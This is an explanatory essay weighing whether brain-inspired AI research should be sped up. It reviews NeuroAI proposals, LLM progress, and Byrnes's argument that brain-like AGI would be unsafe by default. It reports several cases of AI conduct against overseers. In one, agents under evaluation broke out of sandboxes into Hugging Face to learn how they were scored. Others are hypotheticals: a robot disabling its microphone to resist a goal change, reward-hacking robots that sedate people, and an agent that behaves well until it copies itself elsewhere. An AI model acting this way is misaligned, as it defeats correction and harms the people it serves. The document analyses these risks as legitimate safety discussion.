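# Should NeuroAI Research Be Accelerated Despite the Risk of Speeding Brain-Like AGI?

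## What does NeuroAI propose, and is it still a realistic route to AGI?

NeuroAI combines neuroscience with artificial intelligence. Some of this research uses AI to understand brains, but the dispute is over work that uses findings about brains to build more capable AI. The long-term aim of that work is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can figure things out and get things done across the range that humans can. Authors set different thresholds for AGI, which explains some disagreements about when it will arrive.

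Today's leading AI systems are built on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers first train to predict text and then train further. Much of the further training is reinforcement learning, in which a rule called the reward function scores the system's attempts and training shifts the system towards whatever scores well. The reward function therefore shapes the aims the system develops. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to have the aims its designers intend, and current methods are imperfect.

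*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) called for large investments in brain research as a source of better AI. Anthony Zador is a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and the 26 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two founders of deep learning. Steven Byrnes studies the safety of what he calls brain-like AGI, meaning AGI that uses the main algorithmic ingredients of human intelligence, whether copied from the brain or reinvented. He thinks some of this research should come much later than the rest, because knowing how the brain learns would let people build AGI before anyone knows how to give it good motives. Both sides assume that findings about the brain still matter for reaching AGI, an assumption that looked safer in 2023 than it does now.

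### The 2023 proposal

Zador and colleagues begin their argument with past cases in which the study of brains influenced AI and computing. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel worked out how cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to images. Their findings inspired convolutional networks, the image-recognition systems that set off the deep learning boom. Reinforcement learning grew out of experiments on how animals learn from reward, which go back to Edward Thorndike in the 1890s, and later out of recordings of neurons during learning. John von Neumann drew on the little then known about the brain when he sketched the architecture of the modern computer in the 1940s. Zador and colleagues expect neuroscience to yield more such ideas, provided that enough people know both neuroscience and AI.

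The next step in the paper's argument is that matching the perceptual and motor abilities of animals should be most of the work in building general AI, and that going from there to human intelligence should take considerably less. Animals have had some 500 million years to evolve ways of perceiving, moving and coping with surprises, while abstract thought is perhaps 100,000 years old. The paper quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who held that abstract thought works only because this older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. If this is true, it is convenient for NeuroAI, because neuroscientists already study mice, rats and monkeys.

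To measure progress, the paper proposes an "embodied Turing test". An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulated body in a simulated world, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. The idea adapts Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. The test would differ by species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Researchers would begin with simple animals such as worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates. They would use existing recordings of behaviour and neural activity to define each test and guide the design of the controllers. Because evolution quickly adapts the same core skills to new species, the paper suggests that moving from one artificial species to another, or even to humans, "may be straightforward".

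"Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI" listed three abilities that animals share and AI lacked. Animals control their bodies in a physical world. They cope with novelty, whereas a system that beats people at the video game Breakout can fail when a few pixels change, and a self-driving car may treat an empty plastic bag as an obstacle it must avoid. They also use very little energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours.

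The paper then calls for funding for three things. The first is a generation of researchers equally comfortable with engineering and neuroscience, whose hardest job would be deciding which details of the brain's circuitry and chemistry matter for AI and which they can ignore. The second is a shared computing platform for building and testing virtual animals, comparable to a particle accelerator or a large telescope. The third is basic research, both theoretical and experimental, on how neural circuits compute, with the goal of reverse-engineering the brain. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, had already paid for a map of part of a mouse's visual cortex with the stated purpose of inspiring new AI algorithms.

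Engineers often object that nobody studies birds to build better planes. Zador and colleagues reply that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that the analogy fails because aeronautical engineers are not trying to match bird flight, whereas AI researchers do want human-level intelligence. They add that engineers who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would do well to study birds. This is a good reply if the goal is to reproduce animals' abilities. It has less force for a laboratory that wants a machine to prove theorems or run a business, because such a machine might do so without those abilities, as an airliner crosses an ocean without flapping its wings.

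The paper says little about the risks that would follow if NeuroAI succeeded. It says that new training programmes should equip researchers with "ethical tools" so that AI benefits society, and it lists ethics among the things that funding should cover. The only oversight it mentions is of project milestones. It does not discuss the possibility that people might lose control of the systems it aims to make possible, a subject Zador has since worked on.

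### How much does AI owe to neuroscience?

The historical argument is weaker for recent AI than for older AI, and much of the evidence for this comes from NeuroAI's own advocates. Zador and colleagues concede that the neuroscience that inspires AI is often decades old, that exchange between the fields has become far less common, and that NeurIPS, a leading conference that once covered both, now deals almost entirely with machine learning. They also note that LLMs, which have since become the leading AI technology, differ from brains in an important way because they process sequences without the recurrent loops that brains use everywhere.

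Attention, the mechanism at the centre of modern LLMs, is the disputed case. The 2023 paper called it "loosely inspired" by attention in the brain. Three years later, *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a roadmap by Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), listed it among advances that each began as a specific insight from a specific neuroscience finding. The earlier wording is more cautious, and the roadmap gives no new history to justify the change. The roadmap also cites reinforcement learning research that recasts dopamine, the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus in terms of formal learning theories. Those are successes for the joint field, but as described they show AI theory explaining the brain.

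Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) lists landmarks on the way to LLMs, which give a rough sense of how much neuroscience has contributed. They run from neural networks in the 1950s and the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 to modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the architecture of LLMs) in 2017, chatbots that learn from human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The case that neuroscience influenced the earliest landmarks and the reinforcement learning used in the chatbots is very strong, but the case that it influenced the transformer is weak. The list doesn't measure influence, and a field can become important again after decades of little influence. Still, the record better supports the claim that neuroscience supplied founding ideas than the claim that AI needs neuroscience for its next advance.

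### What has happened since 2023

Events have also reversed the order the paper expected, with abstract thought coming first. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% with tools in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

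Progress went further still in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers and by most accounts the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof working with Claude, the company's LLM, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

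Developers built LLMs without first building a machine with a beaver's sensorimotor skills. This counts heavily against the claim that, at least for machines, sensorimotor skill is the hardest part of intelligence and the rest is a short step. LLMs may acquire some sensorimotor knowledge indirectly, because they learn from text written by people with bodies. But that would mean text can substitute for a body across a very wide range of tasks, so the time evolution took to produce an ability still wouldn't show how much engineering effort it requires.

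The other half of Moravec's observation, that things easy for animals are hard for machines, has held up well. Zador and colleagues point out in the 2026 roadmap that the most capable robot in a typical household is still a vacuum cleaner that bumps into the furniture, and that no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. They advocate for NeuroAI and choose examples that support their case, but they also report that robots with learned gaits now walk over natural terrain and that reinforcement learning controllers race drones at champion level. Both results suggest that mainstream methods may close some of the gap between animals and machines without much help from neuroscience.

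Virtual animals have improved but are not yet close to passing the embodied Turing test. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain, roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and the first simulations based on it produce biologically plausible movements. According to the roadmap, a wiring map does not produce behaviour by itself, and modellers also have to add physiology, an accurate body and a world for the body to act on. The roadmap estimates that a coarse-grained model of the mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, is feasible within five years, a primate model in ten and a working model of the human brain in twenty.

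The roadmap came out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025 with about seventy researchers and programme managers. It names three gaps that scaling alone is unlikely to close: physical interaction, continual learning and energy efficiency. Most deployed systems stop learning when training ends, whereas a physician improves with every patient. Training a frontier LLM takes about 50 gigawatt-hours, roughly what 9,500 human brains together would use in their first thirty years.

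These gaps matter to AGI in different ways. The energy gap is a matter of price, and developers have kept paying even though the figure for training has risen about fifty-fold since GPT-3, partly because a single training run serves many users. The lack of learning after deployment looks the most serious, since a system that cannot build on its own discoveries would struggle with any long piece of original work. The complaint has also narrowed over time. In 2023 the advocates wrote that LLMs struggled with basic causal reasoning and physical common sense. The roadmap describes LLMs as "impressively robust" within language and able to solve open problems in mathematics, and it points instead to brittleness in robots, cars and factories.

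In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a fuller report from the same workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) go further. They hypothesise that a body is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for general intelligence, and that LLMs may show only a simulated version of it. Their main evidence is that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. But these examples don't prove that intelligence without a body is impossible. Calling an LLM's intelligence simulated also does little to support their case if the LLM can solve a problem as hard as the Riemann hypothesis.

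### Three routes to AGI

One view is that LLMs, with further training and scale, will reach AGI first. In early 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that systems which "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AGI could arrive as early as 2026. Fortune (2025) contrasted these forecasts with LeCun's view that scaling up LLMs would not be enough, and judged that most academics in the field agreed with LeCun. That judgement predates most of the progress described above, so it is poor evidence now. If LLMs do get there first, a research programme with horizons of five, ten and twenty years will neither contribute much to AGI nor hasten it much. NeuroAI would still be useful for robots, medicine and low-power hardware, and possibly for safety. Byrnes's case for worrying about it would be much weaker, and the risks to focus on would be those from LLMs.

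Byrnes (2025), by contrast, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that is far more powerful than LLMs. As an example of what LLMs cannot do, he gives writing a business plan, founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. He guesses that AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away, while acknowledging how uncertain any such estimate is. In June 2026 he was still citing the company example and still put the chance of sufficiently brain-like AGI well above 50%.

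His reasons concern learning. People build up whole new fields of knowledge over years, and Byrnes doubts that an LLM could do this by training on its own work, because it would make mistakes, train on them, and become more confident and more wrong. One reply is that a system can check its work against something outside itself, such as an experiment or a proof checker. The Riemann proof shows how far this can go when checking is fast and exact, and it makes it very hard to defend a general claim that LLMs cannot do original work. The company is a better test for Byrnes's purposes, because customer feedback is slow, costly and ambiguous, and no program can verify a business plan.

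If Byrnes is right about LLMs, NeuroAI is about as valuable as its advocates say, and it is dangerous for the same reason. The findings that supply the capability LLMs lack would also let somebody build brain-like AGI. So anyone who accepts the 2023 paper's doubts about scaling cannot also dismiss Byrnes's concern by arguing that neuroscience is too marginal to AI. He and Zador largely agree about how powerful the discoveries from brain research might be.

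A third view is that LLMs will fall short of AGI, but LLM-based researchers will find the missing algorithms or help people find them. Alexander's essay is mostly a warning against taking comfort in the need for a "new paradigm". It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted *a* years an *a*/(*a* + *t*) chance of lasting another *t*. Transformers have been the latest big idea for nine years, so the rule gives an even chance of another idea as large within nine more years, and a one-in-four chance within three, because 9/(9 + 3) is three quarters. Modern deep learning is sixteen years old, so the rule gives a one-in-four chance of an idea as large as that within about five years. This is a crude prior, since each estimate is drawn from a single interval, and it assumes that the next big idea would be the one AGI needs. Alexander still treats the results as upper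 bounds on the waiting times, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and AI systems will increasingly add to it.

The essay also predicts that if scaling stalls, the leading laboratories will spend a few months trying existing alternative proposals, then put their computing power behind whichever one works. NeuroAI's published theories and brain maps would be among those proposals. The 2023 paper presents the gap of several decades between Hubel and Wiesel's discovery and working convolutional networks as regrettable. With capable AI systems reading the neuroscience literature and enormous computing power available, it would be unwise to count on another such gap. A human-run NeuroAI programme might matter less as a source of algorithms, since AI systems doing research could produce candidates too, but each published finding could reach an AGI project much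 sooner.

Events of the past two years have made the first and third routes more likely and the second less likely, at least in the form where LLMs stall and people then slowly work out the answer from the brain. They have not ruled it out. NeuroAI remains a possible route to AGI, and several well-funded groups are pursuing it, but the claim that AI must go that way is now much harder to defend.

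### Who is paying

Like the 2023 paper, the workshop roadmap calls mainly for government support. It recommends doctoral programmes and fellowships that place AI researchers in neuroscience laboratories, cheaper access to chip fabrication, and academic use of computing clusters that industry has retired. Its one paragraph on safety covers liability, the manipulation of users and the difficulty of certifying systems that keep learning. Neither document discusses loss of control.

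The large sums have come from private sources. Astera (2025), a research institute co-founded by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced in December 2025 that it would spend at least $600 million over ten years on a neuroscience programme. Its chief scientist is Doris Tsao, a co-author of the 2023 paper, and one of its stated aims is to inspire new ways of building AI. Two months later McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, put the institute's commitment to brain-inspired AGI at more than $1 billion over the next decade. It is unclear whether the two sums overlap. George came from Google DeepMind. He had earlier built a vision system that learned from very little data to break text CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

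Commercial investors are also funding this work. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), citing Wired, reported that investors valued the start-up at $2.5 billion in June. Bezos provided about a fifth of the $500 million. Flourish is developing brain-inspired models that it wants to use far less power than LLMs.

Astera names AGI as its goal and intends to share its research openly, because it believes progress towards AGI goes better when insights are public. McCaleb also presents the work as a safety measure, arguing that designs based on biological intelligence should be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". Byrnes, who says he works for Astera, expects close to the opposite.

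## Would AGI built on brain principles be safe by design?

McCaleb's hope that brain-inspired AI will be naturally aligned depends on where human motives come from. If they come with human intelligence, developers who copy the intelligence will get at least some of the motives too. If a separate part of the brain supplies them, developers could copy the intelligence and leave the motives out. Jeff Hawkins and Byrnes both believe the motives come from a separate part, but Hawkins concludes that brain-like AI would be safe, while Byrnes concludes that it would be dangerous by default.

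### A map without motives

Like LeCun, Hawkins signed the 2023 NeuroAI paper. His company, Numenta, studies the neocortex, the wrinkled outer sheet of the brain that is especially large in humans. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he calls the neocortex the new part of the brain and regards it as the organ of intelligence. The old part is everything else, including the source of hunger, fear and other drives. He compares the model of the world that the neocortex learns to a map, which can show the way to a place but "will not desire to go someplace". He argues that a machine built like the neocortex would not wish to survive, reproduce or rule unless its designers deliberately added such a wish.

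Hawkins thinks a machine could become an unstoppable threat only under two improbable conditions. It would have to accept its first instruction and ignore all later ones, which no designer would want. It would also have to control enough resources to defeat every attempt to stop it, and societies already guard against people gaining that much control, for instance by requiring several people to launch a nuclear missile. He also expects designers to add safety features, much as carmakers add automatic brakes.

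Byrnes accepts most of this picture of the brain, but he objects in *My "Thousand Brains" book review* (2021) that a useful machine cannot be only a map. Hawkins himself says that nobody would want to send robotic builders to Mars and find them lying in the sun. So something has to judge the artificial neocortex's plans. The old brain does this in people, and developers who leave it out must write a replacement.

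Writing the judge's code is hard because the judge contains far less knowledge than the system it judges. A robot building a Mars colony may need an oxygen machine, which needs a gear, which needs a lubricant. The robot has to value the lubricant, but the judge's code has no concept of lubricants, so the judge must learn that value by working backwards from the colony. The code may score the wrong thing, or the learned values may differ from the scores the code would have given. Byrnes finds an example of the second error in Hawkins's book, which has a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain and recommends that it do so.

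A dangerous drive can also appear without anyone designing it. Byrnes adapts an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee and a person walks over to ask for tea instead. The robot predicts that hearing the new order will change its goal and the coffee will never arrive. Because it judges that future by its present goal, switching off its microphone scores better than listening. This is a case of instrumental convergence, in which a very wide range of goals make survival, resources and freedom from interference useful as means. Hawkins's first condition could therefore be met unintentionally. Developers could ask for something more sensible, such as coffee unless told otherwise, but Byrnes doubts that they know how to install such a goal precisely.

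Byrnes has since qualified the argument. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he writes that instrumental convergence is not inevitable, because it comes from preferences about the future state of the world, especially weeks or months ahead, when gaining power has time to be useful. Developers could try to build AGI without such preferences, but he expects competitors to outdo them with systems that pursue long-term results.

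Developers could try to leave motives out and use the map as a tool. Byrnes was attracted to this idea for a month or two but gave it up. He decided that people want machines that act, and that a system without rewards has no good way to learn which lines of thought are worth pursuing. The history of LLMs supports his first point and partly supports his second. Prediction alone produced very knowledgeable models, but developers then added reinforcement learning and turned the models into agents.

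One critic on Numenta's forum told Byrnes to study the basal ganglia, which make decisions by reinforcement learning and receive reward and punishment signals from elsewhere. The critic wrote that those signals are the actual sources of motivation. Byrnes could agree with all of this, since he is asking which signals a developer should supply.

### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

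Hawkins's division of the brain into old and new parts doesn't fit the anatomy well. Birds and reptiles have a structure closely related to the neocortex, and "old" parts such as the thalamus and basal ganglia take part in human thought. Byrnes divides the brain by how each part gets its content, regardless of its evolutionary age. His Learning Subsystem, chiefly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, starts out useless, like a neural network with random weights, and learns from scratch during life. His Steering Subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate. It sends the reward signals that make pain bad and eating when hungry good, and he traces even the desire for justice or friendship to it.

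The Learning Subsystem supplies the ability to understand the world, invent and plan, so a company that wanted a capable machine would have good reason to copy it. The source code would then contain what Byrnes calls a "reward function slot", where programmers could put any reward function they can write. They can't yet write one that reproduces human drives, because nobody knows how the brain computes the social ones, which is why Byrnes wants that research to come first. They might use profit or exam scores instead. The resulting AGI could match people at science and persuasion without caring about anything people care about.

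Growing up among humans would not necessarily fix this. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) imagines someone watching a man queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but has a reason to join the queue only if they already want some. Most people also feel a pull to do as others do, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. Without an equivalent, an AGI could learn human norms thoroughly as facts and follow them only when that was useful. LLMs are different because pretraining turns observation directly into behaviour, so a model that has seen what people write will write the same sort of thing. Byrnes thinks this explains much of why today's LLMs behave decently, and he doesn't expect brain-like AGI to have the same advantage.

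Neuroscience supports parts of this account better than others. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate aggression, and others that coordinate parenting and sociability. The claim that human ideals have a similar origin is an extrapolation. Byrnes defends it partly by pointing to how learning algorithms work. If programmers set the reward in MuZero, a game-playing program, to zero in every situation, it would act at random forever and would not begin to pursue an ideal such as justice.

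The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is more contested. In its favour, cortical circuitry looks similar in areas devoted to vision, touch and language, and blind people use their visual cortex for other things. In a rough survey of opinion in his series, Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a supporter and names *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), by George Ellis and Mark Solms, as the closest published view. The opponents he lists include the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. They come from traditions which hold that evolution built specialised modules or knowledge into the mind, and Byrnes expects them to reject his hypothesis strongly.

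If they are right, copying the learning algorithm would not be enough to reach human ability, and brain-like AGI would be harder to build. The AGI would not necessarily be kind, because innate knowledge of what other people believe is different from concern for them. The argument for nonhuman motives fails only if caring and thinking depend so closely on the same mechanisms that nobody could copy the thinking without the caring. Some intelligent people have very little empathy, which is evidence against that.

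### LeCun's built-in costs

LeCun's design has a place for motives from the start. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how that state would change under different actions. An actor proposes the actions, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules for the task at hand. The sixth, the cost module, measures the agent's "discomfort" as a single number:

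C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Here *s* is a state of the world, perceived or imagined. The designers fix IC, the intrinsic cost, which covers things like pain, hunger and danger. TC, the trainable cost or critic, is a learned forecast of future intrinsic cost. To train it, the system retrieves from memory a past state and the intrinsic cost recorded some time later, then adjusts the critic to bring its forecast closer to the recorded cost.

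To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions and the world model predicts the states *s*[1], *s*[2], …, *s*[*T*] that would follow. The cost module scores each state, and the total for the plan is C(*s*[1]) + C(*s*[2]) + … + C(*s*[*T*]). The system calculates how a slight change in each action would alter this total and uses the result to revise the actions until it finds a low-cost sequence. It then carries out the first action or first few, observes the resulting state and replans. Control engineers have long used this procedure, called model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the system learns the world model and part of the cost.

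LeCun argues that fixed objectives would keep AI safe by acting as guardrails. An LLM's good behaviour comes from fine-tuning, but in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said he wants systems that are safe "by design". His system would predict a plan's consequences and check them against its guardrails before acting. In a 2025 post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he named submission to humans and empathy as the two main guardrails and called them the machine equivalent of instincts. The system would also have many simpler guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives his example of a robot that must not swing its arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

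This is still the plan at AMI Labs, which LeCun founded after leaving Meta. The company promises systems that are "controllable and safe". *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), a set of lecture slides from April, shows a task cost on the final predicted state and guardrail costs on the states along the way.

Separating the modules is an advantage. Byrnes grants that it helps to know where a system keeps its world model and its values, even if each is a mass of uninterpretable numbers. However, the guardrails in the 2022 design give weaker protection than their name suggests, because the design adds costs together. A plan that breaks a guardrail at a cost of 5 still wins if it lowers other costs by 6. The intrinsic cost is also a weighted sum of separate drives. LeCun says it must be immutable, but the configurator sets the weights, so it could reduce the weight on empathy unless designers also restrict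 the configurator. Designers could avoid both problems by making guardrails absolute limits, but they would still have to say what the limits are.

Byrnes's 2023 critique mainly argues that LeCun's proposed design does not solve the problem of making such a machine safe. LeCun's paper suggests giving the machine an "intrinsic cost", a built-in score it tries to minimize, with drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. Each of these gives the machine a reason to resist control, since people might fail to recharge it, hurt it or give it dull work. The paper describes the drives meant to make it kind in only a few phrases, such as finding human pain "unpleasant". Byrnes tried to fill in the details with a scheme in which people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame for human joy, pain, praise and company. Engineers would then train a network on the ratings, freeze it and install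 it as part of the intrinsic cost. But a machine built this way could get an excellent score by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin drips while they thanked it.

### A constructed example

A hypothetical example shows how a reasonable-looking cost can go wrong. A care robot finds a man who has fallen and is crying in pain. Its designers gave it two intrinsic costs: the human distress it can see, scored from 0 to 10, and 1 point for each step that takes effort. It plans three steps ahead, and for simplicity the critic adds only a forecast at the end.

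| | Plan A: help him | Plan B: leave and shut the door | Plan C: sedate him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (distress seen + effort) | 8 + 1 | 8 + 1 | 8 + 1 |
| Step 2 | 6 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 1 + 1 |
| Step 3 | 3 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 1 |
| Critic's forecast | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total cost** | **22** | **9** | **12** |

Given a choice between helping and leaving, the robot leaves, because its cost function assigns a total of 9 to leaving and 22 to helping. The function counts only the distress the robot sees. If the man's distress stays at 8 behind the door, he suffers 24 points over the three steps, against 17 if the robot helps. The designers notice and add a penalty of 15 for leaving a person in distress. This raises the total for leaving (Plan B) to 24, so the robot now prefers helping to leaving. But it can also sedate the man, without calling anyone or treating the injury, for a total of only 12.

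A defender of LeCun could say that this robot is less capable than the one he proposes. LeCun's world model estimates things the robot cannot see, so it would represent the man as still in pain behind the door, and the cost could apply to that estimate. This is a good reply to Plan B, but the designers would then have to find "a person in pain" among the millions of numbers in a learned representation and connect a fixed cost to it, while the representation keeps changing as the robot learns. When a commenter on Byrnes's critique suggested that the intrinsic cost would take such variables as input instead of raw images, Byrnes asked how an immutable module could work with variables that keep changing.

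More data would help with ordinary cases like this one, and designers would catch the door-shutting robot early in testing. Situations unlike anything in the training data are harder. In those, the frozen scorer may be wrong about a state and the critic may be wrong about a plan. The planner makes both errors more likely to matter because it searches for the plan with the best score. If one plan in a million has a mistakenly low cost, a good enough search will tend to find it.

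*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes named after LeCun's proposed world model, suggests changes to the architecture that might solve these problems. Even on this more hopeful view, the design needs to be modified before it is safe.

### The same gap in "The Era of Experience"

David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, set out a related programme in a 2025 preprint, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect superhuman agents to learn mainly from their own experience and less from human data. Rewards would come from measurable signals in the world, and a neural network would choose and combine these to suit the user. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's feedback would correct the choice of signals over time.

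Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way, but objects that every proposed reward has the same defect. An agent can raise a step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. Using feedback from the user to choose among reward functions helps little if all the available ones are dangerous. In a podcast, Silver suggested that a system attentive to human distress signals would change course as soon as its paperclip production began to upset people. Byrnes answers that an agent could also reduce those signals by changing the people, as the care robot does with its sedative. Silver did say that he wasn't claiming to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained.

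One objection to Byrnes is that feedback shapes an agent's values while the agent is still weak. A young system that tried to coerce its user would fail, receive negative feedback and learn not to want such things. This is plausible, because a learning agent does not automatically want whatever would maximise its reward. As Byrnes himself points out, people avoid addictive drugs they would enjoy. But this also means that designers cannot infer an agent's values from its reward function. LeCun's planner is also more likely than a person to pursue a rewarding state it has never experienced, because it applies the intrinsic cost directly to imagined futures.

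Sutton is less troubled by the question. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he asked why people assume that AIs will be terrible and refuse to cooperate when "they don't even exist yet". Byrnes replies that Sutton confidently uses the algorithms of future AIs to reason about their abilities, and could reason about their motives the same way.

### Whether trial and error would be enough

LeCun remained confident when Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about a July incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He called such incidents "totally preventable", blamed leaky sandboxes (the sealed environments meant to contain the agents), and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". But METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent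 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Nobody had asked them to break into another company to find out. These agents were LLMs without LeCun's guardrails, so the incident doesn't test his design, but it does show how far a system's aims can stray from its instructions when developers train it to score well.

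Two weeks later in Seoul, he called AI takeover science fiction, as Park Ji-eun reported for the Korean outlet inews24 in *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"* (2026). He said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets, and that no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take control, because AI advances gradually across many fields. If he is right, engineers will find bad cost functions while machines are still weak and correct them one by one, as aircraft makers have done with faulty parts.

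With that method, developers train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects it to work for years and earn them a great deal of money. He thinks it will fail when an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by behaving well until it has copied itself elsewhere. Aircraft parts cannot hide their faults during inspections, so aviation's record is little guide to this case. Gradual progress would give developers more warning, but that helps only if they find the underlying fault instead of training away its visible signs.

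He also thinks the problem can probably be solved, because human brains already combine great ability with concern for others. He guesses that the innate drives would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, and that nobody yet knows what those lines are. Until someone does, a machine that learns as people do will share their motives only to the extent that its reward function produces them.

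## Which brain research does Byrnes want sooner, and which later?

Byrnes wants researchers to find out how the brain makes people care about one another before anyone works out how the cortex learns. His argument applies an older idea, differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it.

### Differential technological development

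The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper. He argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how quickly different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He concluded that they should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons in place before many countries could build them. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since a ban can be worth having even if it doesn't stop everyone.

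Byrnes uses the idea to choose between kinds of AGI. Ordinary incentives mostly speed up the path AI research is already on, so anyone who wants a different kind of AGI to arrive first has to choose research accordingly. He wants the first brain-like AGI to come from people who already know how to give it good motives. He admits that choosing research this way requires guessing about a very uncertain future, and he hopes only to do better than chance.

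### Drives first, cortex later

In 2023, Byrnes wrote that he wanted researchers to reverse-engineer the hypothalamus and brainstem first, and above all to learn how they produce human social instincts. These regions are the main parts of what he calls the Steering Subsystem. He wanted work on the cortex and the rest of the Learning Subsystem to come second, ideally after a very long gap. If the order is reversed, he argued, people will be experimenting with algorithms capable of AGI, and those who want to make the algorithms compassionate won't know how.

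He thinks neuroscience is following the reverse order. By his estimate, almost all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They study the brainstem mainly where it connects directly to those learning systems, such as the clusters of dopamine neurons that send out reward signals. They want to know how a reward signal changes what the brain has learned, while Byrnes wants to know how the brain calculates that signal, including what makes a friend's company rewarding.

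The cortex may also be easier to understand. Byrnes believes it runs roughly the same learning algorithm throughout, so explaining one patch would largely explain the rest. The hypothalamus is a collection of special-purpose circuits, and understanding the one for thirst doesn't explain the one for parenting. If he is right, researchers will learn how the cortex works, which is the dangerous knowledge, before they understand the hypothalamus, unless someone deliberately changes the order. Some evolutionary psychologists reject the idea of a uniform cortex, and if they are right, the cortex will take longer to understand and the problem is less urgent.

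Byrnes would rather we understood the cortex later than sooner, because a later AGI leaves more time for alignment research, which he considers very important. He also weighs two other considerations. The longer the cortex remains a mystery, the more likely it is that some other kind of AI reaches AGI first, but he doesn't think this counts strongly either way. The rest of the world will also change in the meantime. Relations between countries and computer security could get better or worse, chips will probably get cheaper, and every year brings some risk of an engineered pandemic. He sees no clear reason in these changes to prefer earlier or later.

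The second consideration has mattered more since 2023, because LLMs now seem more likely to reach AGI first. If neuroscientists held back, LLMs would not reach AGI any later, but LLM-based researchers would have fewer published findings to build a brain-like successor from.

### Why he exempts maps of the brain

Byrnes is enthusiastic about connectomics, the mapping of which neurons connect to which in a brain. He says he would happily give up twenty brain-imaging papers for one paper that traces connections between neurons. Connectomics might seem like research he would want later, because IARPA paid for its map of mouse visual cortex in the hope of inspiring new AI algorithms.

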